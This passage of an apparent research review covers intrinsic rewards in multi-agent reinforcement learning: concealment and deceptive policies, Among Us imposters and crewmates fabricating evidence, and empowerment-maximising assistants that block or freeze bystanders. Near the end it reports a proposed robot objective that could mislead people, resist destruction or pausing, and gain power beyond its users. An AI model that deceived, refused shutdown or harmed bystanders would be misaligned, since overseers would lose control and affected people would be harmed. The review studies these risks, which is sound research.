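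Alice trained without Bob, and in the second test she had to give up some reward to hide her goal. She needed a key to open the right door, and a master key that opened both doors lay on a longer path. Bob had a shorter way to the doors, so he could win if he learned the goal early. When Alice had no added reward, or a reward for sharing information, she never took the master key, and Bob beat or tied with her in nearly every episode. When she was penalised for revealing information, she learned to take the master key in about half of the training initialisations, and Bob then beat or tied with her in much less than half of the episodes.

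Strouse and colleagues calculate the information directly from Alice's policy, which avoids the weakness of minimising a predictor-based lower bound. If Alice acts the same way whatever her goal, no observer can guess it from her behaviour. The reverse doesn't hold, since a limited ally may fail to decode what she reveals. (For observers who see only where Alice is, Strouse and colleagues use the information between goal and state, with similar results.)

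Concealment is also different from deception. If Alice always starts by walking towards the wrong goal, a naive Bob will follow her there, but her first step still carries 1 bit of information about her goal, and a Bob who has learned her habit can infer the goal with certainty. A penalty on mutual information therefore discourages a consistent bluff. To reward bluffing, a designer needs a model of how the observer makes inferences. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) assumes an observer that infers an agent's reward from its behaviour, and trains policies that lead this observer to a false conclusion. The policies keep at least 98% of the reward available without deception.

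### Adding a reward to an existing contest

A reversed reward can also help an agent that already has an opponent. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained small language models on a version of the game Among Us, in which four crewmates try to identify one imposter who is killing them. After each message in a discussion, the program prompts every living crewmate for the vote it would cast. If the speaker is a crewmate, it earns the rise in the total probability that the living crewmates give to the true imposter. For example, if a message raises that probability from 0.25 to 0.45 for each of three crewmates, the speaker earns 0.6. The imposter trains on the same reward with its sign reversed.

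The reversed reward gives the imposter quicker feedback on one way of winning, but the rivalry already exists because the game is zero-sum. Imposters learned to accuse others and to imitate how crewmates talk. Crewmates still won 51% to 56% of games after several rounds in which each side trained against the other. Sarkar and colleagues' main comparisons vary the crewmates' training and not the imposter's, so they don't show how much the reversed reward contributed. Crewmates also made up evidence against the real imposter, since their reward depended on what others came to believe, regardless of whether the message was true.

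The same intrinsic reward, with the same sign, can help both sides of a contest. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for correctly predicting what other agents believe. In their game, a team tries to stay near the target, one of two landmarks, without revealing to an adversary which one it is. All the agents in this table form beliefs about the game, and they differ only in the prediction reward.

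| Who earns the prediction reward | Team's return | Adversary's return |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| The team | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| The adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Whichever side earned the reward did better, and its opponent did worse. These results come from five seeds in one simple environment, and Oguntola and colleagues call them preliminary.

### Rivalry as a training device

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which two rival policies, Explore and Control, take turns choosing the actions of a single body. A model fitted to the current episode estimates the probability p(o) of each observation o. Control earns log p(o) during its turn, so it seeks familiar, predictable observations. Explore earns the negative of Control's total reward, so it tries to leave the body somewhere that Control will find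 surprising. There is no task reward, and the policies compete only because their rewards have opposite signs.

Each aim has a well-known weakness by itself. An agent that seeks surprise can get stuck in front of a source of endless randomness, such as a television showing static (the noisy-TV problem). Fickinger and colleagues show why by splitting the entropy of observations into two parts:

H(o) = H(o | s) + H(s)

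An agent can raise the total by visiting more states, which raises H(s), or by staying where observations are random, which raises H(o | s). In their analysis, a surprise-seeking agent spends time in each state in proportion to e^h, where h is the entropy of observations there, in nats. With three quiet rooms at h = 0 and one noisy room at h = 3, it spends 87% of its time in the noisy room. An agent that avoids surprise may instead stay in an empty, dark room.

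The contest makes both the noisy room and the dark room less attractive. Explore gains little by going to the noisy room if Control can leave or switch the noise off, and Control can't settle in the dark room because Explore moves the body on its next turn. Fickinger and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the game brings the body within T steps of every state, where T is the length of Control's turn. The proof requires that different states never look the same, and that every state has a quiet state T steps away that the body can be sure of reaching and returning from. A world with traps or one-way doors would break the second condition.

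Fickinger and colleagues tested Adversarial Surprise in a grid world with four rooms, some of them noisy. Their agent visited every room during training, and it visited more rooms per episode than agents trained with random network distillation, with surprise avoidance alone, or with an older method that used two competing policies. The tactics also grew more complicated. Control first learned to go to a dark room, Explore learned to go back to the noisy one, and Control then learned to lock the door. The researchers also trained agents on four Atari games without showing them the score. Adversarial Surprise scored highest in three, with five seeds each, while avoiding surprise alone did best in Freeway, where unpredictable events mostly mean being hit by a car.

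These are good results for exploration, but they may not require rivalry. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, consider the adversarial version prone to unstable training. They use a single agent that either seeks or avoids surprise for a whole episode. Over time, it favours whichever aim moves the entropy of its experience further from what random actions produce. This agent found the goal in a quiet maze, where avoiding surprise failed, and learned to catch randomly moving butterflies, where seeking surprise failed. Hugessen and colleagues didn't compare it directly with Adversarial Surprise, so it is unclear which is better, but their results suggest that switching between the two aims can provide much of the benefit without an opponent.

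Agents in a cooperative team can also compete with each other. Mai and colleagues' method, which sent two Pac-Men agents to the richest room, gives teammates unequal intrinsic rewards at every step. A central network produces these rewards. It is trained both to raise the team's task return and to bring the rewards closer to a fixed sequence in which 20% of the values are positive and 80% are negative. The method did best in three football tasks and on most of six StarCraft maps. Without the training towards unequal rewards, it did worse on both maps where Mai and colleagues tested this.

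They attribute the gains to competition, but better credit assignment could also explain them. Unequal rewards may help simply because each agent can learn from them how much its own actions mattered. In one football attack, the network gave high rewards to the players who passed, shot and drew defenders away, and a low reward to a player far from the play.

### Competition that leads to specialisation

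Agents may divide their work because they do better by avoiding each other. In *Neural MMO* (2019), populations of agents compete to survive on a large map and spread into more separate regions as the number of populations rises. The rivalry comes from the task and involves no intrinsic reward. The effect requires a map large and rich enough to support a population in each region.

Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, argues that competition alone is enough. Eight learners make predictions from real data on cryptocurrency, commodities, weather, sunlight, traffic or air quality. Li divides each kind of data into four to six regimes, such as rising and falling markets, and supplies five prediction methods. Each of 500 rounds then works as follows:

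1. Draw a regime and show it to all the learners.
2. Let each learner choose a method, based on its past success in that regime.
3. Find the learner with the highest score.
4. Update only the winner, which becomes more confident in its method and increases its affinity for the regime.

A learner's affinities for the regimes are positive numbers that add up to 1. Li's specialisation index is 1 minus the ratio of their entropy to the highest possible entropy. The index is 0 when all affinities are equal, and 0.52 when a learner has an affinity of 0.82 for one of four regimes and 0.06 for each of the others. An optional bonus multiplies a learner's score by 1 + λ × affinity when its favourite regime comes up. With λ = 0.3 and an affinity of 0.8, the score rises by 24%, so a specialist can win with a worse prediction.

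| Data | Index without bonus | Index with λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.256 | 0.764 |
| Traffic | 0.294 | 0.573 |
| Air quality | 0.501 | 0.826 |
| Mean of all six | 0.329 | 0.747 |

Learners that chose methods at random averaged 0.127, so competition without the bonus accounts for about a third of the rise from 0.127 to 0.747. Li calls the bonus an accelerant and not the cause, which is fair because some specialisation appears without it, but the bonus accounts for most of the rise.

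The index also measures how narrow each learner is, not whether the learners differ, so eight learners devoted to the same regime would all score 1. The diversity measures discussed earlier avoid this problem because they compare agents with each other. Better evidence for a division of work is that the populations used 87% of the available methods on average and predicted 26.5% better than learners that all used the single best method. But one learner that switched methods with the regime might do as well, and Li acknowledges not having tested this.

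Two learners with the same affinities can be in equilibrium when there are more learners than regimes, contrary to Li's theoretical argument that one of them would gain by moving to a less crowded regime. For example, if four regimes are worth 1 each and each has two learners with the same affinities, every learner expects 1/2. One that moved would join two others and expect 1/3, so no learner gains by moving. Li's proof mistakenly counts one learner fewer in the new regime, when the newcomer makes one more. Crowding does give learners a reason to spread out, since if all eight shared one regime, each would expect 1/8 and the first to leave would get 1.

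The structure of the niches seems to matter at least as much as the rivalry. Without the bonus, the same contest produced almost twice as much specialisation on air quality as on sunlight, and Li attributes the air quality result to particularly distinct matches between regimes and methods. With only one regime, there would be no work to divide. Li defined the regimes by hand and chose methods that suit different ones, so the niches existed before the competition began.

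Li also compares the populations with standard multi-agent algorithms, which scored much lower on the index. But two quite different algorithms, independent Q-learning and QMIX, have identical scores to three decimal places on all four datasets, which casts doubt on the comparison. A more useful control would keep the same regimes and methods but let every learner update after each round, whether or not it won. Li lists the absence of a competition-free control as one of the study's limitations.

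## How these rewards produce unintended collective outcomes

Adding an intrinsic reward to the task reward changes the game the agents learn. The new game may have different equilibria, so a group can learn it well and end up worse at the task. Agents can also earn high reward while harming others whose interests the reward leaves out.

### A reward that changes the equilibria

Suppose that two agents each choose between task A and task B. They share a task reward of 3 if both choose A, 2.6 if they split up and 0 if both choose B. A designer adds EOI's identity reward with a weight of α. When the agents act alike, the classifier can only guess which is which, so each agent's probability is 0.5. When they differ, it rises to 1 once the classifier has refitted to their behaviour. Each agent then receives:

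| | Both choose A | They split up | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 3 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Identity reward before weighting | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total with α = 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.1 | 0.25 |
| Total with α = 1 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

Splitting up lowers task reward by 0.4 and raises identity reward by 0.5α, so the two effects cancel at α = 0.8. Below that weight, A is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Above it, both agents choosing A is no longer an equilibrium, because either gains by switching to B. The team then splits up and earns less task reward.

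Both agents prefer the split, so neither exploits the other. With α = 1, a designer who plotted only the total reward would see it rise from 3.5 to 3.6, even though the team got worse at its task. Plotting the task reward separately reveals the decline, but the task total can also mislead, as it did in the discarded Harvest runs and in the groups where one member received no reward.

The change may take a while to appear. As long as both agents always choose A, the classifier has no examples of B and may still output 0.5 there, so the first agent to try B loses 0.4 and gains nothing. The split becomes worthwhile only after the agents have differed by chance for long enough for the classifier to learn to tell them apart. A weight above 0.8 could therefore look harmless in a short training run. EOI's poor results in joint foraging fit this pattern, but poor tuning could also explain them.

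### Rewards that leave the equilibria alone

Designers of single-agent rewards met a similar problem decades ago. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall a football robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. A simulated cyclist, rewarded for moving towards a goal, rode in small circles and never arrived. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to added rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

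F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor that the agent already applies to later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and an agent passes through states with potentials of 5, 10 and 15 before the episode ends at a potential of 0. It receives 5, then 5, then −15, a total of −5. Any other route from the same starting state also totals −5, because the agent loses any reward it gained from a rise in potential when the potential falls again. The cyclist would gain nothing by circling, since riding away from the goal would lose the reward gained by riding towards it. The potential must be 0 at the end of an episode, because otherwise an agent could gain extra reward by finishing in a state with a high potential.

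This form, known as potential-based shaping, leaves a single agent's best policy unchanged. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, it is the only form, apart from rescaling the reward, that is safe without more knowledge of the environment, because any other addition may make a worse policy optimal.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several learners. When the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent that receives the shaping reward always gets its original return minus Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. The agent can't change its starting state, so its best reply to the others stays the same. This is true of every agent, so the equilibria are the same however many agents receive shaping. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum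 Stochastic Games* (2014) adds the converse for games in which agents have different rewards. If the added reward isn't potential-based, there may be a game in which it changes the equilibria. It needn't do so in every game, and in the two-task example it doesn't when its weight is below 0.8.

In Devlin and Kudenko's experiment, shaping changed which equilibrium the agents reached but, consistent with the guarantee, did not make them settle on an outcome that wasn't an equilibrium. One agent first chooses between a safe path, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky path, the two agents receive 10 if they then choose the same action and −10 if they don't. Over 100 runs, agents without shaping learned to match on the risky path 72% of the time. Potentials that favoured matching raised this to 100%. Potentials that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0%, and the agents settled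 on the safe path instead, which is also an equilibrium of the original game. They never settled on mismatching, even though the mismatch state had the highest potential.

A fourth group received 10 for entering the risky path and 30 for mismatching, a reward without the safe form. A mismatch then gave a total of 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 for a match and 9 for playing safe, and the agents learned to mismatch. In this experiment, the added reward created an equilibrium that the task didn't have, though the designers chose the bonus to produce it.

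Potential-based shaping therefore preserves the set of equilibria but can change which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko prove that it has the same effect as starting a Q-learner with higher estimates for the states with high potential. The effect of these initial estimates fades for a single agent that keeps exploring. With several learners, the estimates change the early behaviour that each learner encounters from the others, so they may end up at a different equilibrium.

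### Why intrinsic rewards lack this form

An identity reward gives an agent reward at every step for being recognisable and never subtracts it later. If a designer used the classifier's probability as a potential instead, an agent would gain reward on entering a recognisable state and lose it on leaving. With γ = 1, standing still would add no reward, so the four agents idling in their corners would have no reason to stay there. The classifier changes during training, but that alone is not an obstacle, because Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the guarantee still holds when potentials change over time. *MARS-RA* (2026) uses changing potentials to add learned scores for each agent's contribution to a team.

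The influence reward is harder to convert because it depends on the state, the action an agent took, the actions it might have taken and the other agents' current policies. Novelty rewards depend on everything the agent has seen before. The original theory assumes that a reward depends only on a single step from one state to the next, and, as Forbes and colleagues point out, almost no intrinsic reward does. An earlier method was said to convert any single-step reward, but later work proved that it protects only the first action of an episode.

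Forbes and colleagues devised conversions for rewards that depend on an agent's whole history, and proved that these conversions leave the best policies unchanged. In two small grid worlds, the conversions kept an agent from settling on a worse policy and in some cases sped up learning. The proof applies only to a single agent whose intrinsic reward does not depend on its future behaviour, so it excludes most empowerment rewards. *ARMS* (2026) analyses when a changed reward preserves the equilibria of several agents, and compares automatic shaping with potential-based shaping on tasks with rare rewards.

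Converting an intrinsic reward to potential-based form also prevents it from making agents value influence or difference for its own sake, which a designer may want. An agent's behaviour can't change the total it receives from the converted reward, so the reward can only guide learning. If the task doesn't favour specialists, a potential-based identity reward can't make specialisation an equilibrium. A designer who still wants specialisation has to change the game, which risks producing unintended outcomes.

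### What fading the reward can repair

A simpler remedy is to reduce the weight to zero during training, as Jiang and Lu did in their larger tasks. The agents are then playing the original game by the end, so its equilibria apply again. In the two-task example, the agent on B gains by switching to A once the weight falls below 0.8, and the team recovers the 0.4 it had lost if that agent still tries A occasionally.

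Recovery is easy there because one agent can make the improvement alone. In Wildlife Rescue, if an added reward has led a team to rescue B, the team continues to do so after the reward is gone, because neither agent gains by switching to A alone. Fading out the reward restores the old equilibria but doesn't move the team to the best of them. It also can't supply experience that the agents never had. Forbes and colleagues note another drawback, that the intrinsic reward is absent for part of training, so the designer has to balance its benefits against its harm. Son and colleagues' epigraph method avoids that trade-off in principle by keeping the reward but forbidding any loss on the task. However, a team that rescues B can satisfy this constraint without ever finding A.

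### Noise, toys and private niches

Agents may also find intrinsic reward in a part of the environment that is unrelated to the task. In the research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) argues that all rewards based on information have this weakness, and that different rewards lead to different traps. An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching unpredictable noise, which is known as the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for empowerment gains nothing from noise it can't control, but can get stuck playing with a controllable object that has many settings.

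A dial with 16 settings that an agent can turn to any position in one step offers log₂ 16 = 4 bits of control, twice as much as walking on an open grid with four moves. An agent rewarded for effective empowerment gets the most reward by turning the dial at random forever. Rewarding information about the state of the world helps against some kinds of noise, but it isn't safe either. In Belikov's example, each throw of a fair die gives a reward of ln 6, or about 1.8 nats, because the agent learns which face came up.

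Researchers have observed the noise trap in single agents. Forbes and colleagues cite a maze where experimenters deliberately placed a flickering screen, and a developer who accidentally ran into a version of the problem while training an agent to play Pokémon, where the bushes are visually noisy. The toy trap follows from the formula, but it is still a conjecture because Belikov only proposes an experiment to test it.

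Other agents might disrupt such behaviour by disturbing the dial, competing for it or changing the environment so that playing with it is no longer rewarding. Belikov expects this disruption to fail when the other agents are predictable, or when agents tacitly divide the toys between them.

Such a division needs no communication. Suppose there are two dials, and that when both agents use the same one, each agent's setting survives half the time and is otherwise replaced by a random setting from the other agent. An agent's control over a shared dial is then 1.2 bits, compared with 4 bits for a dial of its own. Once each agent has a dial, neither gains by moving to the other's, so the arrangement is an equilibrium. It would also look like specialisation even though the agents do no work, because each has a settled place and an identity classifier could tell them apart.

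Agents can also earn reward by exchanging meaningless messages. Suppose one agent sends a random symbol from an alphabet of eight and the other always repeats it back. The sender's choice fully determines what it observes next, so it has 3 bits of control, and if the agents take turns, both can earn the maximum. In Jaques and colleagues' version with messages, the listener's actions earned only task reward, so it had a reason to ignore useless symbols. Two agents rewarded only for empowerment have no such reason. Belikov argues for both empty exchanges and tacit division from the definitions and from biology, but both are still conjectures because he has not tested them with learning agents.

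Belikov's proposed remedy is to make every action use up energy. Low energy would make an agent's movements weaker and less reliable, which would lower its empowerment, so the agent would have to look for food even though it receives no reward for eating. This would probably interrupt the play but might not end it, since a well-fed agent could go back to its dial. Belikov suggests comparing stationary food with prey that tries to escape, and adding a toy, a noise source or a communication channel to see which of these traps appear.

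### When helping one agent harms another

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies harm to a bystander, whereas the agents in the earlier examples harmed only their own task. An assistant learns to help a user who shares a space with the bystander, but the assistant's objective doesn't include the bystander.

Their measure is built on effective empowerment. For a given assistant policy π, let J(π) be the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps discounted. The bystander's loss is

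D = J(reference assistant) − J(learned assistant)

and the learned assistant disempowers the bystander if D is positive. The measure picks up a kind of harm that a check on reachable states would miss. If a door still opens, but now only when the assistant chooses, the room behind it is still reachable even though the bystander has lost control over getting there.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when such a loss must occur. Some of the assistant's actions give the user more control and the bystander less. Suppose that the learned assistant takes such actions five more times per episode than the reference assistant would, and that the bystander loses at least 0.4 bits each time (ignoring discounting). The bystander then loses at least 2 bits from those actions, and loses overall unless everything else the assistant does differently gives back at least as much. The theorem does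 little more than add up gains and losses, and it doesn't predict how often a trained assistant will choose such actions, which had to be determined by experiment.

The test environments were five-by-five grids with walls and boxes. The user and bystander walked to their own goals, and a new goal appeared whenever an agent reached one. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. In each layout they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with standard errors of 2 to 5 percentage points.

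| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Rewards that aren't based on information can therefore cause this harm too. The assistants that inferred goals disempowered the bystander in 49% to 96% of layouts, compared with 27% to 56% for those that maximised empowerment. The difference was not significant in the first two rows but was clear in the last two. More ability could also reduce the harm. Under the empowerment objective, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant no longer had a body and could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that it then had more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander.

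These percentages count any positive loss, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect could appear to disempower the bystander in about half of the layouts through estimation noise alone. The 96% is far above that level, but most of the other rates are near or below it. The layouts were also atypical, because the generator placed the user where boxes hemmed it in, so that it needed help.

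### Blocking, neglect and freezing

Yang and colleagues looked at sample episodes from the layouts with the largest losses to see how the harm came about. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them back sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach it. This happened when the assistant maximised empowerment but not when it inferred the user's goal. In another layout, an assistant that could also pull boxes moved them from the sides of the grid to make a narrow gap, then stood in the gap until the user came that way. The gap appeared in only some training runs.

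The assistants without bodies did harm by not acting. In one layout, the bystander started trapped behind a box in a corner where the user's goals never appeared. Freeing it never helped the user, so the assistant learned to leave the box in place. An assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

Freezing occurred mostly when the assistant used goal inference. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and that freezing the bystander removes the noise. The empowerment calculation instead assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the assistant already allows for these movements and gains less by stopping them. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis, which could be tested by changing what the calculation assumes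 about the bystander.

The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of objective. Yang and colleagues compare each trained assistant with one that acts at random. A random assistant sometimes moves the box and frees the trapped bystander by accident, so leaving the box in place counts as a loss, which it would not if the comparison were with having no assistant. In the last row of the table, the random assistant also sometimes freezes the bystander, which lowers the standard for the trained assistant. This may partly explain the low figure of 27%.

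Their estimate of empowerment also differs from the definition. It measures how much an agent's first action affects its position three steps later when everyone, including the assistant, otherwise moves at random. It therefore reflects how the assistant has arranged the grid, but not what the assistant will do next.

Only the assistant learns in these experiments. The user and the bystander follow fixed path planners, so a bystander that is repeatedly blocked can't learn to avoid the assistant or push back. The bystander's loss might shrink or grow if it could adapt. This loss is a side effect of one agent's objective, unlike the outcome with the linked pendulums, where two agents each sought control and one ended up holding the other down. Yang and colleagues cite *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) in connection with the worry that many such inadvertent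 losses could gradually erode human control. Their experiments show individual losses on small grids, but don't test whether losses accumulate across many assistants.

### Counting the bystander too

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, where agents needed a key to enter their goals. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those 106, an assistant that maximised the sum of both agents' empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer.

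Yang and colleagues call this joint empowerment and credit it to van der Heiden and colleagues, whose version measured the whole team's control at once instead of adding two individual amounts. Neither version prevents one individual from losing empowerment. For example, the user and the bystander might each have 2 bits of empowerment. If moving a box would give the user 1.5 bits more and the bystander 1 bit less, the sum would rise from 4 to 4.5 bits, so the assistant would move the box.

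Different weights would change which trade-offs the assistant accepts, but someone has to choose the weights, and Yang and colleagues see no objective basis for deciding whose control matters more. The assistant would also need to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

### Rewarding human power directly

Even with one person and no bystander, empowerment can be the wrong thing to maximise. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives the example of a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can connect the person's controls either to the goals or to a board of seven switches that affect nothing else. On the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.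 With the goals connected, the person can reach any of the four at any of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore chooses the board, and the person can't reach any goal.

The same work considers rewarding goal revelation, the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens. This reward ignores the useless switches, but it can't detect when goals lead to the wrong outcomes. Suppose a person wants tea or coffee, and a machine delivers the right drink 90% of the time and otherwise breaks down in the same way whichever drink the person wants. What happens reveals 0.9 bits about the person's wish. If someone swaps the two outputs, it still reveals 0.9 bits, but the person never gets the right drink. A high chance of attaining one's goals guarantees a minimum of goal revelation, and goal revelation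 guarantees at least as much empowerment, but neither guarantee works in reverse.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from attainment instead. For every goal g that a person might have, C(g) is the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, discounted for delay. The robot needs a model of how people pursue goals, but doesn't have to guess which goal anyone has. A person's power is

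I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Someone who can certainly reach any of four goals has 2 bits. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the power is log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, less than the 1 bit of someone with two certain options. (The exponent 2 is their suggested value, and any exponent above 1 favours reliable options.) The switchboard adds nothing to this measure unless some goal depends on the switches.

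For several people, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual amounts into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with least power. Take ξ = 1 and return to the assistant with the box, treating both agents' 2 bits as power in this new sense. At first P is −log₂ (1/4 + 1/4) = 1. After the assistant moves the box, the user has 3.5 bits and the bystander 1, and P falls to 0.77. A robot maximising P would leave the box alone, although the plain sum of power rises. With ξ = 3, taking away a person's last bit of power can't be justified by any gain to seven others who started with one bit each.

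The full objective also combines P over time, giving extra weight to periods of low power and lowering the score when prospects are uncertain. The robot favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always take the best one, because the score may be wrong (soft maximisation). Heitzig and Potham derive several attractive consequences in simple models. For instance, if people give mistaken commands 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, the robot asks for one confirmation before it does something irreversible. They haven't yet tested this objective at scale or with real people.

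They also list several consequences that a designer may not want:

- The robot may mislead people about each other. In a dilemma where people defect only out of fear, it could raise everyone's measured power by convincing each person that the others will cooperate, whether or not this is true.
- It will usually prevent people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. It normally lets them pause it, but may refuse if it expects them to do so often or if they depend on it heavily.
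- It may gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

Heitzig and Potham reply that these things happen only when they increase people's measured power, so it isn't clear that they are bad. Here they assume that the measure captures what matters about power, which is the point in dispute. They also expect it to miss some important aspects, and give this as a reason for maximising it only softly.

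The measure also depends on the robot's model of the world, so a robot that wrongly believes people can reach their goals has no reason to help them. An earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), warns that training might produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model, and calls for independent attempts to break the whole approach. A robot that could influence the list of possible goals could also raise its score without giving anyone more power.

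*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* suggests monitoring a deployed system with a separate estimate of how much outcomes reveal about what people wanted, and doesn't claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective. The system should never receive this estimate as a reward, because training on it would corrupt the estimate. Calculating it requires a log of how often people achieve their goals and how many of the possible goals an average episode satisfies. If there are four possible goals, people succeed 90% of the time and each episode satisfies one goal on average, then outcomes reveal at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits about what people wanted. If people never succeed, the lower bound is still 0.42 bits, because consistently failing to get something is also evidence of what a person wanted. Anyone using the estimate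 as a monitor therefore also has to check the success rate.
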